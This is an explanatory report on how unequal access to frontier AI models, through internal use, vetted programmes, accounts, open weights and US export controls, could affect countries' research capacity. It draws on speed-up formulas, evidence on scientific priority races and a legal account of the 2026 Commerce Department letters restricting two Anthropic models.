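# Preferential access to frontier AI models and its effect on national research capacity

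## What preferential access to a frontier model means

Preferential access to frontier AI models means that some researchers can use the most capable AI systems earlier, more fully or more cheaply than others can. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. If science comes to depend on these systems, countries that build none may fall behind in research, or they may do well as customers. The outcome depends a good deal on who can use which models, and when.

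Scientists already use AI in very different ways. King (2026) distinguishes assistants that search literature, write code or analyse data under close human direction from agentic systems, which plan and carry out whole computational studies, and from self-driving laboratories, which also choose and run physical experiments (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). A chemist without a good assistant works more slowly, but lacking an agentic system is closer to having fewer staff. King expects such systems to make science faster and cheaper, and warns that they could also "concentrate scientific power".

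### How a researcher reaches a model

A developer finishes training with a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and the software to run the model. Whoever holds the file decides who else may use the model and on what terms.

Employees of the company that made a model have the most direct access to it. Developers use some models internally for months before customers can use them, and some models never go on sale. Outsiders cannot apply to use an internal model and often do not know it exists. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so those firms make most decisions about access and release.

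Other researchers get access when a developer approves them. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public later or never. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). About 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries later got access. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with guardrails, but kept the fuller Mythos 5 for vetted users (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It still separates vetted from public access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and the current public Fable are the same underlying model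 with different safeguards.

How much that difference affects a researcher depends on the field. On a benchmark of agentic scientific research, the public version scores almost the same as the restricted one, 74.6% against 75.3%. But Fable models block professional biology and drug-development queries, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains, and biologists and chemists without special approval have to use the company's Opus models instead.

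OpenAI similarly restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, someone authorised to represent the organisation must apply, pass verification and describe the research and its intended use. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates the service. There are two tiers, and approval for the lower one does not carry over to the higher. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to other departments at the same university, so a university e-mail address is not enough to get access. Academic labs at US universities have their own plan, but labs elsewhere need a business or enterprise agreement before they can apply. OpenAI screens applicants because of the risk of misuse. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the same capabilities as useful for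 developing therapies and possibly helpful to someone planning biological harm.

Most researchers get access to a frontier model by opening an account. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the user reaches it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. This is the most common form of release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released with API access. Some accounts are free, and some developers subsidise scientists. Anthropic, for example, offers a plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit labs, and any researcher may apply to the company for up to $50,000 of usage credits per project.

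The remaining route is to download the weights, a kind of release Chinese developers favour. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) explains that open-weight models attract people far from either country because users can modify them and run them on their own machines without paying per use. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Qwen 3 from China's Alibaba, then turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because it needs less computing power and fits on a phone. Nobody can revoke a downloaded model, and sensitive data can stay on site. However, users need their own hardware, and the best open-weight models are less advanced than the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the gap was about four months in the first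 part of 2026.

### Who is left out, and on what ground

People miss out on a model for four reasons that are easy to confuse: their employer, their nationality, their location and their money.

Two hypothetical biologists in San Francisco can differ on all four. Mira is a US citizen who works for an AI developer. Tomás is a Brazilian spending a year as a visiting researcher at a local laboratory, while his university in Recife still pays his salary.

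- **Employer.** Mira uses an internal model that Tomás cannot apply for. So do her colleagues, whatever their field.
- **Nationality.** If the US government bars foreign nationals from a model, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Constellation Research, before lifting the order, Tomás loses access on American soil and Mira does not.
- **Location.** Tomás's own laboratory is in Recife, so it cannot join OpenAI's academic plan for US universities. His hosts could apply for theirs, but that approval would not follow him home.
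- **Money.** Mira's employer absorbs the cost of whatever she runs. Tomás pays for his account out of a Brazilian grant.

If Mira resigns and takes a post at a local university, she loses access to the internal model that day, even though her nationality and city haven't changed. If the developer hires Tomás, he gains access, but an order based on nationality could still bar him from using the model, even as an employee.

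Location matters most where American companies do not offer their services at all. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot and open weights, had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It attributed DeepSeek's rise partly to restrictions on US services there. DeepSeek also did well across Africa, where the obstacle was more often having to pay for an upgrade or not having a credit card.

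*Artificial Intelligence for the few*, by AI Governance for All, roughly gauges affordability by applying a United Nations broadband target to ChatGPT's $20 and $200 monthly plans. Under that target, a service is affordable if it costs at most 2% of national income per head. The $20 plan meets the target only where average income exceeds $12,000 a year. The $200 plan would require $120,000, and the analysis found no country where it met the target. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of the $200 plan costs more than the average annual income. This probably overstates the problem for scientists, whose institutions can pay for them and who may qualify for subsidised plans, but it shows how hard it would be for a doctoral student to pay out of pocket.

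Of the four grounds for exclusion, employer and nationality are the most important to distinguish, because most leading developers are American and an advantage for their staff looks like an advantage for America. Exclusion by employer shuts out everyone except the staff of a few firms, including nearly all American academics. A mathematician in Michigan has to wait just as long for an unreleased model as one in Warsaw. The developer's country benefits only indirectly, because the staff mostly live there, their discoveries are credited to it, and those who leave for a nearby university or start-up take their know-how with them. The size of that benefit depends partly on whether talent still moves to where the developers are. Stanford HAI found that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. Exclusion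 by nationality favours the country directly, because it shuts out all foreign researchers at once.

When a developer's own staff reach a result first, that is evidence of a gap between the developer's employees and other researchers. It is evidence of a gap between countries only if American researchers outside the company also do better than foreign ones.

### Which countries build frontier models

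The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from February 2026 and got somewhat lower numbers, which it breaks down by country. Both counts depend on a curator's judgement of what is "notable", based on historical significance and citations as well as capability. Stanford HAI also counts a model towards a country if even one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there.

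| Country | Some developers or models | Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 50 |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 30 |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, Naver | 5 |
| France | Mistral | 1 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, Sakana, Rakuten | not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models | not listed |

China is at the frontier with the United States, though usually a little behind. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese model by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one test of front-end coding, according to Axios's *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

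Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, with data from late 2025, found that only the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel had a model among the top 200. It put China's best model 5.3 months behind the frontier and South Korea's 5.9 months behind, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Some of the weaker developers also depend on the stronger ones. Sakana claims that its Fugu Ultra performs on a par with Mythos, but the system uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts, so it would presumably suffer too if Washington cut off access to them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power, meaning a country of some weight other than the United States and China, can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

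### What a country could lose

National research capacity is a country's ability to produce, check and build on research, including its people, tools and institutions. That is too broad to test directly, but four parts of it can be measured.

*Output* is how much research a country produces. Publication counts and natural experiments both give direct evidence of it. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a sudden ban changes access for one group but not another. Leading in model building does not mean leading in output, since the United States leads in notable models but China leads the world in AI publications and citations.

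*Priority* means reaching important results first. A country could publish as many papers as ever and still lose priority if researchers elsewhere solved the best problems before its own had the tools. Publication totals don't measure this, so the evidence has to come from particular fields, especially mathematics and cryptography, and from comparisons of what the withheld models can do that the available ones cannot.

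*Checking* is the ability to test other people's work, either by repeating a result obtained with a restricted model or by examining the model itself. Legal documents, terms of access and experience in those same fields bear on this. Nearly everyone starts with little ability to check. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which Stanford HAI says makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results and validate safety claims, among other things. The United Nations panel describes most governments as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

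Effects on *keeping and training researchers* take the longest to appear. Relevant evidence includes surveys, migration records, and the history of scientists who lost or gained other inputs, such as journals or foreign colleagues. The panel warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing talent. Yet Switzerland and Singapore, neither of which is among Microsoft's seven, have the world's most AI researchers and developers per head. A rich country, at least, evidently does not need a frontier developer to keep such people.

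### Access, computing power and everything else

Access to a model is permission to run it, and computing power is the hardware that runs it. A country can have either without the other. A student in a country with no data centre can use Fable through an account, because the model runs on the developer's chips. Even a large national supercomputer cannot run Mythos, because its owners do not have the model's weights.

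Compute is distributed less evenly than accounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This distribution determines who can train a frontier model. It has much less effect on who can use one, but it still matters in two ways. Downloaded weights are useful only to those with the hardware to run them, and the largest open models need a lot of it. Agentic research also uses a lot of computation, which users of closed models pay for by the token, a fragment of a word. Mythos 5.2 starts at $40 per million output tokens, so a $50,000 budget buys at most 1.25 billion. One person asking questions would never use that many, but a lab running hundreds of agents for weeks might.

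How much compute and access together matter depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy's (2026) term in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* for the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a country loses little if it is cut off, because it can download something nearly as good.

Even full access can be of little use. The United Nations panel describes a sequence from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes, and a country can get stuck at any step. The first obstacle is connectivity. NE Herald's *The AI boom is real* cites a Microsoft estimate that nearly four billion people still lack the basics for using AI. *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper on participation by countries outside the AI powers, also lists training data drawn mostly from English and an uneven spread of talent. Language can determine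 whether an account is useful. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 a perfect 100, so for a time a Korean speaker had a much worse tool than an American with the same subscription.

Skill is the hardest of these to buy. The panel found that teachers who do not use AI most often name a lack of knowledge and skills as the obstacle. Building the models does not give a country's people those skills either. At the end of 2025, the United States ranked 24th in the share of working-age people using AI, at 28.3%, and the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 64%. Those figures cover anyone who opened a chatbot, not scientists in particular.

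## How an access gap could weaken or spare a country's research

Suppose two countries have equally good researchers, laboratories and budgets, and differ only in the AI models their researchers can use. The effect of that difference depends mainly on how much of the work AI can do. A simple formula shows why, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its inputs for a whole country.

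Let s be the share of research time that goes into work AI can speed up, and let m be how many times faster AI makes that work. Everything else takes as long as before. A project that once took a year now takes (1 − s) + s/m years, so the overall speed, compared with working without AI, is:

speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer runs with extra processors. The table compares a country where m is 5 with one where m is 3.

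| Share of work AI speeds up (s) | Speed at m = 3 | Speed at m = 5 | Lead of the better-equipped country | Highest possible speed with any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 5% | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.92 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 3.57 | 43% | 10 |

If m doubles every year, it takes about nine months to go from 3 to 5, so the worse-equipped country is always using what the other had about nine months earlier. But even in the bottom row, that country works two and a half times as fast as it would without AI. It does more research than ever while falling behind its rival. The lag matters a lot to a team that wants to be first, but much less to a hospital that wants a treatment.

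Estimates of s vary widely. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project, so making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design: if writing candidate designs takes 20% of the time, doing it twenty times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. The paper adds that in real work people can do some tasks in parallel. They can also use the time they save to take on more problems, at least where the extra work is routine, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out. Counting the tasks a model can do is not a way to find s either. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, warn that averaging over tasks can mislead when the tasks form chains or bottlenecks.

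If s, the share of work that models speed up, stays fixed, a nine-month lag matters less as models improve. At s = 0.9, the newer model gives a 43% lead when it speeds up that work fivefold and the older one threefold (m = 5 and 3), but only a 21% lead when the values of m are 20 and 12. But better models also take over new kinds of work. If the newer model speeds up 90% of the work fivefold and the older one speeds up only 70% of it threefold, the lead is about 90%. The tasks that only the withheld model can do may therefore matter more than its speed on tasks both models can do.

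In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) presents a fuller model based on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The simple formula is the model's extreme case, in which no amount of extra analysis can make up for a missing experiment. In a milder case that Jones often uses, with s as a share of spending, the two leads would be about 10% and 52% instead of 5% and 43%. Even in this case, progress would speed up only 2.25 times if machines accounted for a third of research spending and became infinitely productive at their present tasks. If such machines also took over 90% of what human researchers now do, progress could speed up as much as 225 times. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones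 in drug development and particle physics.

Economists disagree about how long bottlenecks will hold back the wider economy. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that large gains will not come until AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can take off despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

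### Why a small lead could matter more

In the formula, a country that works 5% faster gets 5% more done, but in a race for one particular result, it may get all of the credit for being first. If two otherwise equal teams start a problem on the same day, and it would take either of them two years without AI, the team with m = 5 finishes about a month earlier when s is 0.3 and about three months earlier when s is 0.9. Luck and skill would still decide many real races, but the better-equipped team would win more often than it would with equal access.

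Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the penalty for losing a race to publish in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a shared database before publication, where it stays hidden from competitors until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein used these records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had independently finished the same structure. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the two papers' combined total, and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scientists in a survey had expected losing papers to receive 59% fewer citations.

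The split depends on the labs' reputations. When a well-known lab beat a little-known one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the little-known lab won, it got only 46%. A country whose labs are little known abroad would therefore get a smaller share of the citations whether its labs won or lost.

The total effect on a country would have been small in the years Hill and Stein studied. Only 5% of projects were in such late-stage races, so a country that lost every one would have had roughly 1% fewer citations than if it had won them all. A model that could solve many open problems within weeks would create far more races. Losing may also do more harm in pure mathematics, because a second proof often adds less than a second experiment, which helps confirm a result.

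Fear of losing can itself make research worse. In the most competitive races, scientists uploaded their structures two months sooner and the work was significantly worse, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. A team that believes its rivals have a better model might rush in the same way, even if they don't.

A lead can also compound if researchers use one model to build the next. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies thousands of times under different assumptions about their technology, hardware and use of AI. In some runs, technology spread to the follower and the gap closed. In others, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even without AI that improves itself, because wide use can produce data for better models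 and profits can pay for more hardware. However, the result assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably. A summary of the report, with the same title, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded.

The two outcomes are so different because of how growth compounds. Countries that grow at the same constant percentage rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if growth itself keeps speeding up, whoever is further along pulls away. Forethought thinks the leading country could outgrow all the others combined, but only if it tried hard to. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought much less effort would be enough. Leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace, so they would not speed up a hundredfold just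 because the leader's research did.

The argument that an advantage in access compounds is stronger for AI developers than for a country's science as a whole. A developer's engineers can use an internal model to build its successor, which scientists in fields such as botany can't do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. If companies do keep them internal, the gap between developers' staff and all other researchers, including American ones, could widen every year.

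In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that researchers without access suffer a further injustice, "epistemic extraction", because the papers they keep publishing help train models they cannot use. These researchers lose nothing they had before, since their papers remain available to everyone, but they get little in return.

Jeannot also expects researchers to move to the few institutions with advanced AI. They have good reason to move if access depends on employer or location, but much less if it depends on nationality, which moving would not change.

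Checking other people's work is harder without the model that produced it. Jeannot fears that researchers outside the best-equipped institutions will lose the ability to challenge those institutions' results. Researchers who have access to a model may also lose that access. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) illustrates this risk with the US government's suspension of Fable.

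Access to a different frontier model may not provide much of a check either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared errors in chemistry and physics across frontier models from four providers and found a correlation above 0.8 between any two models' errors. If one model gets an answer wrong, a second may well make the same mistake. A laboratory that repeats the experiment by other means provides a more independent check, and it may not need a frontier model.

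### Why a follower might lose little

A discovery is not used up when somebody uses it, so doing the same research twice is mostly worthless, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Once the leader publishes a result, followers can start from it. A country that produces 2% of the world's research relies on others for the remaining 98%, so faster science abroad gives it more to build on even if its own tools stay the same. This only works if the leader publishes and the followers can read the journals, which scientists have at times lost access to.

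Hill and Stein's data show that following another team has advantages and drawbacks. Teams that were beaten after their first experiments but before they had finished the structure often used the winner's structure to help solve their own, and wrote more about what the protein does. But they took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the end. A published success also helps followers avoid some dead ends, though failed attempts seldom appear in print.

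Followers also gain when developers release their models, and developers have good commercial reasons to do so. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a developer has only a few months after a broad release to earn back its costs before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Europe's experience partly fits this argument. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that delays had generally become less common. In the first five months of 2026, every public release reached both markets without delay, but developers gave several models only to selected users.

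Imitation could instead lead developers to restrict access. In distillation, a company trains its own cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that reports partly credit distillation for the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek. Distillation requires nearly unrestricted access to the stronger model, so the better followers get at it, the more reason leaders have to limit that access.

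In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) accept that markets might spread AI's benefits without special programmes, since software is easy to distribute and poorer countries are growing markets. They also warn about dependence on foreign systems, which can leave a country vulnerable later even if it is well supplied now.

Other inputs to research may be scarcer than models. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI scientists will run short of physical resources and experimental tests before they run short of promising ideas. If so, s is small and an access gap does little harm. King lists other things AI-assisted science needs, including good datasets, automated laboratories, specialised instruments and technical staff, and finds these concentrated in wealthy countries and large companies.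 A rich country with excellent laboratories could manage with a slightly older model. A poor country without such laboratories would gain less from a new model, and would be behind with or without it.

Having less access to AI might help a country train researchers. Castellacci and colleagues worry that AI takes over the tasks through which doctoral students learn to do research. They describe two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Average learning was the same, but those who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. A country without access would avoid the loss of understanding but also miss the gain, so this is a weak argument for going without.

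### Whom withholding delays

Restrictions often aim to delay dangerous users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which users they actually delay. In Commey's model, a laboratory has an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders, for example in cybersecurity. It can:

- keep the system under controlled access
- give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later
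- publish the weights immediately with safeguards
- publish them immediately with almost none

Commey considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and scattered defenders, such as maintainers of open-source software. When access is restricted, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for a substitute. They might build one, use a foreign release or buy access through an intermediary, and adversaries might steal the weights. Each of these two groups finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

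A discount rate ρ makes later use count for less. The expected discounted time a group has the capability is then:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more use of the capability than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. Publishing the weights adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, then at the baseline rates publication adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'.

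That does not settle whether to publish. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain almost the full capability, and nobody can recall the weights. Commey therefore calculates total welfare as discounted benefits minus discounted harm, minus a one-off loss for what cannot be undone:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, H the flow of harm and I the irreversible loss. Harm rises with the adversaries' capability and with casual misuse, and falls as more defenders use the model. In a simplified version, publishing can become better than control if adversaries find substitutes fast enough, because control then delays them very little. But if casual misuse is severe, control can still be better, however fast adversaries find substitutes.

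Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. But the share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions. The percentages depend on the assumptions Commey chose and do not measure how often each policy would be right in practice.

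A head start is useful only if defenders deploy the model before adversaries find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to deploy it, and adversaries take an average of three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do hardly any better. A foreign university that gets early access but needs a year to approve the software could have the same problem.

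### Applying the model to nationality

Commey does not discuss nationality, but the comparison of waiting times applies to any two groups that find substitutes in different ways. Suppose Washington bars all foreigners from a new model to slow down China. China has its own developers, and its agencies may be able to steal model weights. The Recife laboratory of Tomás, the Brazilian visiting researcher, depends on what others sell or publish. If China finds a substitute sooner, the ban delays Brazilian scientists more than it delays China.

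Nationality is a poor guide to how long researchers wait for access, since even those from the same country can face different delays. A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan and a Chinese state laboratory are subject to the same rule, but the student has far fewer ways to get around it.

By Commey's equations, if Americans can use the model from the first day, an excluded group loses 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years of use. That is about 0.95 years at Commey's baseline rate for defenders, with ρ at 0.35. The loss would be 0.30 years if the average wait were only four months, the lag Edwards and Emberson estimated for open models. But Commey warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as a given user's wait. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a laboratory without them must still wait for somebody to host the model or make a smaller version.

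Commey's conclusions about welfare apply less well here. Commey counts the defenders' work as a benefit, but a government that bars foreigners may care little about their research or may want them to fall behind. Commey's model also assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, but one Chinese open-weight release could end the wait in Beijing and Recife on the same day. The model leaves out partial access too. A researcher who loses the best AI model usually still has an older one, which is the m = 3 case in the speed formula. Finally, Commey considers a single AI model, but developers keep releasing better ones, and each new restricted model starts another wait.

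### Predictions to check against the evidence

Suppose a ban suddenly lowers researchers' m from 5 to 3. According to the formula, their output should fall by 30% if s is 0.9 and by 5% if s is 0.3. Mathematicians and programmers should therefore lose much more output than particle physicists. If all these fields lost equally, that would be evidence against the formula. If none of them lost output, either researchers found good substitutes quickly or the models were not helping much.

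If released models catch up with the restricted ones, the country's research loss should fade within about nine months. If the loss keeps growing after researchers regain access, that would suggest that early advantages compound. The country should also start losing priority for discoveries before its research output falls.

A ban on foreigners should also open a gap between American and foreign academics, which models that developers keep internal should not do alone. Among foreigners who had used the banned model, those in countries with no developer and little hardware should lose the most. If Chinese researchers lost more than Brazilian ones, it would be wrong to apply Commey's result to nationality.

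Migration data are another test, though a slow one. If access depends on a researcher's employer or location, more researchers should move to American companies and universities. A lasting ban based on nationality should not have this effect, because foreign researchers would still lack access after moving.

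## The legal record: who may use which model

### Country lists and ownership limits

Developers made the first rules about who could use a frontier model, and they based those rules on location. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where people may use their services. Both lists cover most of the world but leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. Someone in Shanghai who uses a virtual private network to get around the restriction breaks the terms of service and may lose their account. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking API requests from places not on its list.

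Such a rule applies by location rather than citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Toronto can open an account, but a Canadian who moves to Beijing cannot. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation itself operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use its models to improve rival ones. Under the ownership rule, the Singapore office of a Chinese drug company lost access, while a Chinese pharmacologist at a Singaporean university kept it.

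Chinese scientists shut out by these rules can still use strong models from domestic developers, but Russia and Iran have no comparable developers.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government's first attempt to control AI models applied to their weights, the files that contain a trained model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the framework dealt with chips, but it also created a control code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

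Exporting weights above the threshold would have required a licence. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them. Under the framework, companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen allied countries could generally receive closed weights without applying for a licence. The eighteen included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland was left out, as were Brazil, India, Israel and Switzerland.

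Few scientists would have noticed the rule. A researcher in Warsaw could have kept using a closed model through an account, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers. The rule would have mattered if a developer had wanted a Polish company to host the model, for instance so that hospital records could stay in the country.

In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep enough of the AI Diffusion Rule for companies to start preparing. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several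 possibilities, including a stricter worldwide licensing system with no favoured allies and narrower controls on places where smugglers trade in chips. When Commerce decided a year later to restrict a model, it had no control code for model weights in place.

### The executive order and the letter of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models. A developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners",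 which it would choose together with officials. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. A scientist outside that group would wait through the government's 30 days and then through the partners' head start, which the order does not limit. The order does not mention universities. The possible recipients it names are government bodies at every level and organisations that run essential services, including utilities, small banks and rural hospitals.

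Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company that a particular item or transaction now needs an export licence. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, and Commerce does not normally publish them. According to Just Security, the department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers. This one applied to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and to every foreign person.

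In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Under the letter, a German professor in Boston with a green card could therefore have kept access to Fable, while a German colleague on a work visa would have lost it. Lutnick also required a licence for sending the models abroad, so the letter may have covered an American on sabbatical in Berlin. The letter certainly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg obtained the letter and reported it on 16 June, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* summarised the threat behind it.

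### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company told customers it had to do this "to ensure compliance". Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The practical problem was establishing users' nationality. An ordinary account needs an e-mail address and a means of payment, neither of which reveals it. Business accounts are harder to check because one account may serve thousands of employees, who may not know which model they are using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and sales software that sent requests to Fable in the background. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's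 *License to model* (2026).

This was the first rule written to treat American and foreign users of a frontier model differently, but both groups lost access to Fable on the same evening. Anything researchers measured during the suspension therefore reflects the loss of a model, not the added disadvantage foreign users would have faced if Americans had kept it.

During the suspension, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply with the order. If there were another order, a developer that holds such data could cut off only foreigners.

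Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers in allied countries got no warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that foreign access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. That conclusion is hard to dispute after June.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

The Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos, the more dangerous of the two models. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to "their foreign national employees" or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that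 Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, which the company had designed for the general public, remained unavailable.

The order makes some sense if the aim was to help defenders first, but it did nothing for science. The annex favoured particular employers, and a foreign engineer at a listed American company regained access to Mythos while an American physicist got no access.

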